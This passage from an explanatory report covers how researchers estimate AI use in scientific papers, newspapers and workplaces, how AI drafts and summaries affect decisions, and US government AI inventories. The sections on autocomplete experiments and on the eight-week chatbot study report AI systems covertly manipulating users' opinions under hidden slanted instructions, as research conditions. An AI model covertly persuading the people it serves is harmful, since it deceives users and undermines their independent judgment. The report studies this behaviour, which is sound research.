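Liang and colleagues tested the method on their own mixtures of human and AI text, and its estimates of the AI share (α) were within 3.5 percentage points of the true value. For September 2024, it estimated α at 22.5% in computer science abstracts and 7.7% in mathematics abstracts. However, it also estimated 2.5% for mathematics in November 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect, so about a third of the later mathematics figure may be error. Using a model just to proofread the text raised the estimate by only about one percentage point.

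The AI sample is the weak point, because scientists may use different models and prompts from those the researchers used. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) point out in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that two groups applied mixture methods to computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got estimates of 18% and 35%.

The mixture method has also produced one of the few estimates of AI use in peer review. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that AI substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline.

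### Counting excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) did not use an AI sample in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, so they avoided the problem with such samples. They borrowed their method from Covid pandemic studies that compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

The preprint *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024) describes a way to estimate AI use from word frequencies. For each word, the researchers calculated the share of abstracts that contained it each year. They extended the line through the 2021 and 2022 shares to 2024 to get the share expected without chatbots, then subtracted this from the actual share. The share containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected, so at least 4.5% of abstracts had presumably gone through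 a language model.

Counting groups of words gives a higher minimum estimate of AI use than counting single words. The researchers counted abstracts containing at least one of 222 rarer words, then abstracts containing at least one of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights". The two groups had no words in common, but both showed an excess of 11 percentage points. The published version, which used more data, gives a minimum of 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024.

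These are minimums because an AI-edited abstract may contain none of the marker words, and one that would have contained them anyway adds nothing to the excess. A change of topic is unlikely to explain the rise. The surge of new vocabulary during Covid consisted of subject words such as "respiratory", whereas almost all the excess words in 2024 were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

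Holzwarth and colleagues turned the minimum into an estimate. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", against an expected 33%. Only the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word could add to the excess, so AI must have affected at least 17/67 of them, or 25%. In general:

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

Here β is the share of documents with AI help, q is the share that contain a marker word, and p is the share expected to contain one without AI. If the group of marker words is large enough, almost every AI-assisted document will contain at least one, and the minimum comes close to β.

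This method, applied to 1,194,287 biomedical papers, gives an estimate of AI use in 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers for December 2025. The 89% is the share of papers with signs of AI help anywhere in the text, so it is not comparable with Liang and colleagues' estimate, which is a share of sentences. In random 255-word excerpts, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

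Scientists who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it, and the method would count their own words as AI use. Even a small drift in how people write would change the estimate considerably. In the word group that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, 95% of the 2025 papers contained a marker word. Their estimate of 68% AI use for the whole year implies that they expected about 84% of papers to contain one without AI. If human habits alone had raised that to 88%, the estimate would fall to 58%. They tested the method on simulated data and got within two percentage points of the truth, but the simulation used known human word frequencies, so it could not test for drift. They argue that drift changes writing more slowly than direct AI editing does, and that some writers now avoid the marker words. It is fairly safe to conclude that most of these papers had some AI help,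 but the figure of 89% is much less certain.

### Correcting a detector's count

A detector scores one document at a time and flags those that look AI-written. Its false positive rate is the share of human documents that it wrongly flags, and its detection rate is the share of AI documents that it catches. If a researcher knows both, a little algebra gives the true share:

True share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

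Suppose a detector with a 2% false positive rate and an 80% detection rate flags 3% of a collection. The true share is (3 − 2) / (80 − 2), or about 1.3%. Among 10,000 documents, roughly 128 would involve AI. The detector would flag 103 of them, along with 197 of the 9,872 documents written without AI. If the false positive rate were 3% instead, the true share would be zero.

The excess-word method uses the same algebra, with a marker word instead of a flag. The best check on false positives for both methods is to run them on the same kind of documents from before 2022.

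Correcting for a low detection rate can raise the estimate. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of articles in the journal JAMA Network Open as of March 2025, compared with between 0% and 2.2% in each month before chatbots became common. But it flagged only 40% of the articles whose authors said they had used a language model. With 40% as the detection rate, the true share would be 24% to 28%, more than double the flagged share. This estimate is rough because some of those authors may have used AI too lightly for the detector to register.

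Estimates are also less reliable for small collections. If a council ran the detector with the 2% false positive rate on 200 letters, it would expect four false alarms even if nobody had used AI. Six flags would be 3% of the letters, but chance alone would produce six or more about one time in five.

### Detected use and disclosed use

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison outside science. The researchers ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on articles from 1,528 newspapers, then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, to see whether any mentioned AI. Of those 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI. At least one author is affiliated with the company behind Pangram, so it helps that they also ran a competitor, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero agreed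 with 98% of Pangram's human labels and 78% of its AI labels.

Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, analyzed 46,500 abstracts and 29,544 reviewers' comments submitted to ten cancer journals from 2021 to 2024. The publisher required authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than 25% did, according to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). That percentage presumably covers only authors who appeared to have used AI. If it covered all authors, nearly everyone flagged could have disclosed their use.

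| Documents | Estimated AI use | False positive rate | Disclosure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 186,507 US newspaper articles, June–September 2025 | 9.1% of articles | 0.10%, from older opinion pieces | 7 of 200 flagged articles | Russell and colleagues |
| 11,959 abstracts submitted to cancer journals, 2024 | 23% of abstracts | 0.22% | Fewer than 25% of authors | Evanko and Di Natale; Price |
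| Computer science preprints, February 2024 | 18% of sentences in abstracts | 2.4%, from November 2022 | 2 of 200 papers | Liang and colleagues; Holzwarth and colleagues |

The cancer journals also banned AI in peer review late in 2023. The number of reviewers' comments that the detector flagged as AI-written fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter, then began to climb again. Evanko and Di Natale call this a drop of more than 50%, but it is a drop of 26%. In 2024, the detector flagged 4.8% of 7,211 comments, with a false positive rate of 0.03%.

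Other studies compare disclosure with surveys or with the number of journals that have a policy. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) found that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 submissions to BMJ Group journals, which required disclosure. Surveys at about that time found that 50% to 76% of researchers used AI in their research, though not necessarily in every paper. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (He and Bu, 2025) draws on a search of some 164,000 published papers. About 70% of the journals in that study had an AI policy, but only about 0.1% of the papers published since 2023 disclosed any AI use, according to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026).

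Disclosure depends heavily on whether anybody asks for it, so the gap between detected and disclosed use should not all be treated as concealment. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports that the share of engineering articles with a disclosure statement rose from 1.1% in 2024 to 3.7% in 2025, and that these articles were concentrated at one publisher. That publisher, Elsevier, asks authors for a separate declaration.

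Detectors and disclosure statements can also capture different uses of AI. In *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, about one in eight papers with AI-like prose disclosed AI use, and about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use had AI-like prose. Most economists who disclosed AI use described help with data or code, which a detector of AI prose cannot pick up.

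A disclosure might not describe how the authors used AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found the same statement in 95 submissions to one conference.

### The exception of mathematics

Mathematicians disclosed AI use much more often over the course of 2026. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclose AI contributions.

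For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, the mathematician De Bie (2026) checked by hand all 152 new preprints in two fields over five days in September. Of these, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics itself, eight reported using it only for things such as language or figures, six reported using none, and 85 had no statement. De Bie wrote to every paper's authors, and several promised to add a statement.

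The difference probably arises because AI now supplies proofs and ideas, which mathematicians regard as part of how they got the result. A biologist may consider help with English too minor to mention. De Bie thinks the 53 papers understate mathematical use, but nobody can check this with a text detector, because a mathematician can write up an AI's proof entirely in their own words.

### Why an estimate is not evidence against a person

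In the earlier example with 10,000 documents, the corrected estimate of 1.3% is accurate, but people wrote about two-thirds of the 300 flagged documents. A manager who disciplined the author of every flagged document would mostly punish people who had not used AI.

The reliability of a flag depends on both the detector and how common AI use is in the group being tested. Pangram flagged 9.1% of all the newspaper articles, but only 0.71% of those outside the opinion pages at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. If its false positive rate was 0.10% in both groups, about one flag in 90 was wrong across all the newspapers and about one in seven at the three national ones. Errors may also be more common for some writers within a group than for others. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors misclassified English learners' writing as AI-generated.

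Mixture and excess-word estimates are even less useful as evidence against an individual, because they don't classify individual documents. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 68% of the 2025 papers in their country comparison had AI help, but only 28% of the British papers did. A British paper belongs to both groups, and neither percentage is evidence of what its author did.

Even a correct flag does not show how AI was used or who used it. Evanko and Di Natale could not distinguish text that AI had generated from text that it had translated or edited, and an employer might allow some of these uses and forbid others. The person who used the AI may also not be the author. Russell and colleagues found a newspaper article that appeared to be human work except for a quotation, which probably came from a source who wrote it with AI. They warn readers not to treat their results as accusations.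 An employer who is suspicious of a report needs evidence about that report, such as earlier drafts, a log entry or the writer's own account.

### Use that leaves little or no trace

Writers can edit out the signs of AI use, and some now avoid words that readers associate with chatbots. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers may be better at noticing and deleting unnatural phrases. If so, part of the difference in estimated AI use between Britain and other countries would reflect editing rather than actual use.

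Short passages give any detection method little text to analyze. unslop (2026), a company that makes a detector, describes a paper whose main text scored above 70% for AI writing, although its abstract alone scored below 20%. Many work emails are shorter than an abstract, and autocomplete may add only three or four words to an email. The use of such embedded features is therefore among the hardest to detect in the finished text, although the vendor's log may record it.

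Someone who only reads AI output may leave no trace of it in what they write. If an official reads an AI summary of a long complaint and then writes the refusal unaided, the letter is human writing, even if the summary left out the complaint's strongest point. If the West Midlands officer put Copilot's answer about the West Ham match into their own words, a detector would have had no basis for flagging the sentence. Checking West Ham's fixture list would have exposed the error but not shown that it came from an AI tool.

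## When a suggestion or summary changes a decision

AI use is consequential when it changes a decision. If an official rejects a complaint because an AI summary left out its strongest point, her use of AI was consequential even if she wrote the letter herself. Accepting suggested phrases all day is not consequential if she sends the same letters she would have sent without them.

### Comparing decisions with and without AI

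To find out whether AI changes decisions, an experimenter can randomly give it to some people and withhold it from others. If the two groups approve different shares of applications, the AI must have changed at least that many decisions:

Share of decisions changed ≥ |approval rate with AI − approval rate without AI|

The true share can be much higher, because opposite changes cancel out. Suppose an office has 1,000 applicants, and AI summaries lead it to refuse 20 it would otherwise have approved and to approve 20 it would otherwise have refused. The approval rate stays the same, but 40 people get a different answer.

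The comparison can also show that an AI error made no difference. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. The researchers then checked notes that six doctors had written by hand for the same six cases, and 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item. If a doctor would have left the item out anyway, the draft is still flawed, but using it didn't cause the omission.

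AI output that changes a decision can improve it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors, but not those of specialists. Biased lists greatly reduced the gain.

How often people use an AI feature does not show whether it changes their decisions. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) put the use of AI-drafted replies at 19.4%, based on the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York. But a doctor may use a draft that matches what she would have written anyway, or discard one after taking an idea from it. The amount of AI text is no better as a measure. A chatbot's 300-word form letter may change nothing, whereas the false match in the West Midlands Police report took only a sentence.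 Even the "high-impact" categories in government inventories sort AI by the kind of decision involved and do not record whether the AI changed any decisions.

### Suggestions that appear while someone is writing

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested autocomplete on 1,506 Americans, who each wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest used a GPT-3 writing assistant with hidden instructions to argue either for or against social media. Its suggestions appeared whenever a writer paused, and the writer could accept them word by word.

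Separate judges then rated the opinion in each sentence. Writers whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Writers with an assistant still wrote, on average, 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. Haste explains part of the effect, which was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes.

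The suggestions also shifted the writers' own opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided, so the suggestions changed the answers of roughly one in ten people or more. Only 10% of writers called the suggestions unbalanced when they matched the writer's view, and 30% did when they opposed it.

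The researchers had not asked for opinions before the task, so they could not track how each person's view changed. A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci that included Jakesch later ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, and asked for opinions beforehand in the second. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, people wrote about standardized testing in schools while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favor of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those of people who wrote unaided. Another group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing, which had a weaker effect than the autocomplete.

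In the second experiment, the team recorded participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with slanted suggestions from GPT-4 shifted toward the position the suggestions favored, while those of the unaided writers did not.

About 30% of the people who saw suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of them, yet their opinions also shifted. This finding is less certain than the main one because people chose whether to accept suggestions. But Jakesch and colleagues found that writers who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted none probably started out further from the model's position, which would make the shift look smaller than it was. A count of accepted suggestions would miss the influence on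 these people.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people beforehand and others afterward that the assistant was biased, but neither group's opinions shifted any less. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Roughly three-quarters of the people with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

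These people knew they were using a writing assistant, but most did not recognize its slant or its effect on them. An employee can likewise know that a feature is AI, say so in a survey, and still be unaware that it changed what she wrote.

The experiments show that slanted suggestions can change opinions, but not that the suggestions in ordinary email programs do. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant, and 86% of the full sentences their model suggested supported the intended side. A commercial product might lean much less, or lean in different directions on different subjects. All three models are also several generations old. The explanations Williams-Ceci considers, such as people adjusting their opinions to fit what they have just written, do not depend on a particular model, so the effect probably persists with current models, but its size could be quite different.

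### Errors that get past a reviewer

When AI supplies a complete draft, the worker checks it instead of writing one. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 primary care doctors did this in a simulation. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. A third failed to address signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

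In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts that contained four errors. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged, and 90% said the drafts were trustworthy.

Because every doctor worked from drafts, the experiment cannot show how often they would have made these mistakes without one. A doctor who writes her own reply may also miss the signs of a blood clot, but she would have no reason to copy someone else's misspelled drug name. The misses are strong evidence that review is unreliable, but only some of them would count as consequences of using AI.

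An experiment with mammograms comes closer to isolating the effect of a suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, showing them a suggested category for each that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

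The researchers made up the suggestions themselves rather than using a language model. The study also compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so some of the drop may reflect the loss of useful help. Even so, a radiologist who gets four in five cases right with correct suggestions and one in five right with incorrect ones is plainly letting the suggestion decide many cases.

Review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a survey of research on voice technology, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make a sentence read strangely, so they may be easier to spot than a language model's fluent mistakes. But doctors catch some of those too. The emergency discharge study found one fabrication in its 50 drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six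 doctors deleted it, and the least experienced doctor left it in.

Doctors also seem to use drafts more cautiously in practice than in Biro's simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that few clinicians in live trials adopted them and that nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. But editing is weak evidence of careful checking, because a doctor can rewrite the greeting and leave the wrong advice in place. Editing can also take longer than writing a reply from scratch, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. C4TBH's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports that the study tested drafts from the Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT,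 Llama, Aloe and Qwen model families. The drafts often contained errors or failed to ask relevant follow-up questions, so errors are not confined to the models of a few years ago.

The most detailed recent count of failures concerns AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products, mostly in August 2026. Their checking process confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the three products recorded what patients had said in telephone consultations as findings from a physical examination.

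The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strictly errors are counted. Fox and colleagues used AI models to confirm or reject possible errors. When they gave one model the same sample with two sets of instructions, it confirmed 9.3% under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones. The products also had no access to patient records, which would have supplied some of the names and dates they invented. Without those two kinds of failure, the figure falls to 24.8%.

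Multiplying 31.3% by the two-thirds of errors that Biro's doctors missed would not give a reliable estimate of how many signed notes are wrong, because Biro and colleagues selected four serious errors in messages, whereas scribes' failures vary in severity and the doctor who checks a scribe's note was present at the consultation. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant, though they could judge only the errors they had found.

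A full estimate would need one more figure:

Consequential errors = drafts × share of drafts with an error × share of those errors missed × share of missed errors that change what happens next

If a hospital sends 10,000 drafts a year, 5% contain an error and doctors miss the error in two-thirds of those, about 333 errors go uncorrected. If one in ten of these changes a patient's treatment, about 33 patients are affected; if one in two does, about 167 are. Fox and colleagues measured how often drafts contain errors, and Biro and colleagues measured how often doctors miss them, but neither study followed missed errors through to treatment. Even with that data, the estimate would include errors that the doctors would have made without AI.

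### What a summary leaves out

A reviewer who checks each statement against the record can find false statements but not omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, argues that a lawyer can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research the AI tool was supposed to do.

That may be too pessimistic as a general rule. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But those doctors had the patient's message in front of them and could see symptoms missing from the draft. People usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the file, and then the argument about legal research applies in full.

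A second AI model is not yet a good substitute for that reading. In the same paper, Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for an AI checker on pairs of medical notes, one correct and one with a single flaw. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the checkers scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at spotting added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at spotting missing ones. It helped to have the checker first list every fact in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

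Omissions become a question of fairness if they fall more heavily on some people than on others. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this with the records of 617 older people receiving care from a London council. Rickman made a second version of each record that changed only the person's gender, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" with the same illnesses and the same flat. Four models then summarized both versions at six length settings. The standard that Rickman applied is called counterfactual fairness:

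P(Ŷ with A = a | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ with A = a′ | A = a, X = x)

Here Ŷ is the model's output, A is the person's gender and X is everything else in the record. The output is fair to a person if it would have been equally likely with the other gender in the record and everything else unchanged. This is the same kind of comparison as the test for consequential use, with gender in place of AI.

Google's Gemma failed the test, with 15,065 words about physical health in its summaries for the men and 14,391 in those for the women, a difference of 4.7%. The men's summaries described people as "unable" to do something 373 times, compared with 276 times in the women's, and used "complex" 167 times, compared with 105. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. The other two models, BART and T5, both from 2019, showed some differences.

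Gemma's gap in physical health words was small on average, at one word in every five or six summaries across 3,702 summaries for each gender, but individual pairs could differ a great deal. One man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the matching woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications". Another man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the matching woman was "independent and able to maintain her personal care". Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million checks, so the differences came mainly from what Gemma left out or softened. A reviewer who checked each sentence in the woman's summary against her file might therefore find nothing false.

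Rickman tested small models from 2024, a seven-billion-parameter Gemma and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. The two behaved so differently that neither result can be assumed to apply to newer models, including later versions of Gemma and Llama. A council would have to run the comparison on the product it uses, which it can do because Rickman published the code.

*Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* describes a study of a somewhat newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that examined accuracy rather than gender. Grolleau and colleagues (2026) evaluated 100 of the model's clinical summaries and found invented content in two and omissions in 25. They rated one summary as capable of moderate harm. Google has since released stronger models, but this result supports the view that omissions remain a problem after invented content has become rare.

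An unsupported statement in one AI-written document can also spread to the next. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added AI-written notes to hospital records that predated language models. Some of the notes suggested diagnoses that nothing in the record supported, and AI summaries of the records repeated them. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries found ten such cases, and in all ten the diagnosis was still described as only possible. A doctor who reads "possible heart failure" in a summary could order a test because of a note that another department's software wrote months earlier. The doctor would not know that the test stemmed from that note, and the hospital's usage log would not show the link.

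None of these studies of summaries observed a decision. Rickman argues that the differences could affect how much care a person receives and how quickly, and that a face-to-face assessment would correct only part of the problem. That is plausible, but Rickman did not test it. A direct test would give social workers one randomly chosen summary from each pair and ask how many hours of care the person needs.

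### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

An assistant's hidden influence doesn't always change its users' opinions, even over a much longer period than the autocomplete experiments covered. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid 3,160 people to use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third did too, but finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

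On a yes-or-no version of the question, covert persuasion shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the single open conversation shifted it by 21. The uncertainty range for the covert shift is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it could easily be zero. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small covert effect. The table compares this effect with other results in standard deviations, which allow comparison across different scales.

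| How people encountered the argument | Topic | Shift in opinion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete while writing a post | Social media | 0.19 to 0.22 | Jakesch and colleagues |
| A slanted chatbot, after researchers paid people to discuss the topic with it | Social media | 0.17, and 0.10 three weeks later | Velez and colleagues |
| Covert arguments over eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use | Basic income | 0.034 | Velez and colleagues |
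| One openly persuasive conversation | Basic income | 0.36 | Velez and colleagues |

The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to persuade users about basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economics news and suggested topics to create more openings. By contrast, someone writing about standardized testing with slanted autocomplete sees arguments on that subject at almost every pause.

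Rarity is only part of the explanation. The instructions raised the share of users who received at least one covert argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. They also came up while the user was thinking about something else. People who received more of them were no more persuaded.

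Autocomplete differs in that it offers users words for a view they are already forming. Williams-Ceci's finding that autocomplete shifted people's opinions more than a list of the same arguments did suggests that writing itself contributes to the effect. The timing of the surveys may also matter, since both autocomplete studies asked for opinions soon after the writing task. Dolan notes that nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks. In the social media test by Velez and colleagues, more than half of the shift remained after three weeks, which gives some reason to expect that an autocomplete effect would not vanish immediately.

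A suggestion can also change a document without changing the writer's mind. If a housing officer accepts "we are unable to help" where she would have written "we cannot help until you send proof of income", the tenant may give up.

The relevance of the covert persuasion result to workplaces depends on how people use the tool. The result gives good reason to doubt that a slightly slanted general chatbot will change the politics of employees who mostly ask it about spreadsheets. It is much less reassuring about a drafting tool that an office uses for every refusal letter, or a summary that a recruiter reads for every applicant, because in those cases the AI contributes to the same kind of judgment each time. Velez and colleagues also used only hidden instructions, and note that a company could make a chatbot more persuasive through training.

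### How much of this goes unrecognized at work

None of these experiments measures how much consequential AI use in workplaces goes unrecognized. The autocomplete studies measured both influence and awareness, but on essays that the researchers had assigned. The doctors in Biro's simulation did realistic work but knew that AI had written the drafts. Rickman compared texts and did not involve users. Multiplying the share of people who were unaware in one study by the share of decisions that changed in another would not give a valid estimate for any actual workplace.

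An employer could measure an AI feature's effect on decisions by switching it off at random. Suppose a benefits office handles 20,000 similar applications and shows its staff an AI summary for half of them. The staff refuse 34% of applicants when they have the summary and 30% when they do not, so the summaries changed at least 400 of the 10,000 decisions. After each decision, the office asks staff whether AI affected the outcome. If they say yes in only 100 cases, they failed to recognize at least 300 changed decisions, even if all 100 answers were right.

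The method needs many similar cases. With 1,000 applications in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of at least four percentage points about one time in twenty. The method would also miss changes that cancel out. To find those, the office could have a second employee decide a sample of the same cases without the summary, then compare how often the two disagree with how often two employees disagree when neither has the summary.

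## Government inventories of AI use

A government that wants an overview of AI use across hundreds of offices usually asks each office to list its uses of AI. The US federal inventory is the most useful example because its rules on embedded AI features have changed twice since 2023.

An executive order of December 2020 first required federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) now issues the instructions and combines the agencies' lists. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their uses.

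### The exclusion of common products

The 2023 instructions excluded "AI embedded within common commercial products" from agencies' inventories, with word processors and map navigation systems as examples. Congress had used similar wording in the 2022 law, whose definition of an AI system excludes the same two products. Neither text explained what made a product "common".

In February 2024, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, objected to excluding common commercial products from the inventory. In *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), the committee accepted that agencies had little reason to disclose ordinary uses of Microsoft Office or an iPhone. But private companies also buy facial recognition software and license plate readers, so a federal police agency could have called those common commercial products too. An agency could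 even build a predictive model about people in Microsoft Excel. The committee concluded that a use's purpose, not the tool's commercial availability, should decide whether it belongs in the inventory. Its formal recommendation was narrower, covering only law enforcement uses that affect people's rights or safety.

OMB went further than the committee had asked. Its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) did not exclude commercial products at any agency. It required agencies to list AI "embedded within other systems or applications" and to include a use when in doubt. OMB also asked whether each use relied only on off-the-shelf or free products, so readers could filter those entries out.

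The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed 11 agencies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that their listed AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Some of that growth may reflect the wider inventory rules rather than new AI, as happened when the Census Bureau broadened its survey question.

### Twenty uses on one form

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* calls individual reports on every off-the-shelf use "impracticable" but adds that the law does not allow agencies to omit these uses entirely. Agencies may therefore report 20 common uses collectively, listing each one once even if it occurs in many offices.

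The 20 descriptions include writing first drafts, improving written communications, summarizing long reports, sorting incoming email, transcribing meetings and using AI tools in word processors. They also include more trivial uses, such as planning a route on a map or unlocking a phone by facial recognition. The law gives the word processor and the map as examples of products to leave out, but both are on the list. Agencies must still make a separate entry for embedded AI that fits none of the 20 descriptions and for any use they consider high-impact.

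The US International Trade Commission, which investigates whether imports harm American industries, reported no AI beyond commercial products of this kind. Its form has 11 rows, of which these are seven:

| Use | Does the agency do this? | Product | Licenses or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing first drafts | Yes | M365 Copilot | 1–100 |
| Summarizing long reports | Yes | M365 Copilot | 1–100 |
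| Sorting incoming email | Yes | M365 Copilot | 1–100 |
| AI tools in word processors | Yes | M365 Copilot | 1–100 |
| Transcribing or summarizing meetings | Yes | M365 Copilot, Teams | 1–100 |
| Selecting news articles | Yes | Meltwater | 1–100 |
| Booking travel | Yes | SAP Concur | 1–100 |

All 11 answers in USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) are yes, and every row has the same range, 1–100, in a column that does not separate licenses from users. Nine of the rows name Copilot. Because the same people could be counted in more than one row, those nine could cover anywhere from one person to 900.

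The form is still more informative than the old exclusion, under which the public would have learned none of this. Someone who wants to question the commission now knows which product to ask about. But the form has no column to show whether a "first draft" is, for example, an invitation to a staff meeting or a section of a ruling on imported steel.

Agencies may also miss features when they fill in the form. OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) contains the copy completed by a small commission that hears workplace safety disputes. The form lists commercial examples, including SaneBox and OpenPaas for email sorting and Otter.ai, Evernote and Fireflies for meetings. The commission answered no to both uses, which may be correct, but an official who checks for those brands could easily overlook a sorting feature in the office's existing email program. As in the surveys of managers and firms,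 the examples probably influence what people remember to report.

### Who decides that a use is high-impact

Each agency classifies its own AI uses, applying a test from an OMB memorandum of April 2025. A use meets the test if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, safety, or access to credit, housing or a job. A use can meet the test even if a human oversees the decision.

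OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, screening job applicants and detecting fraud against government services. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reopen the question at any time. OMB receives the explanation only if it asks, though agencies must publish summaries.

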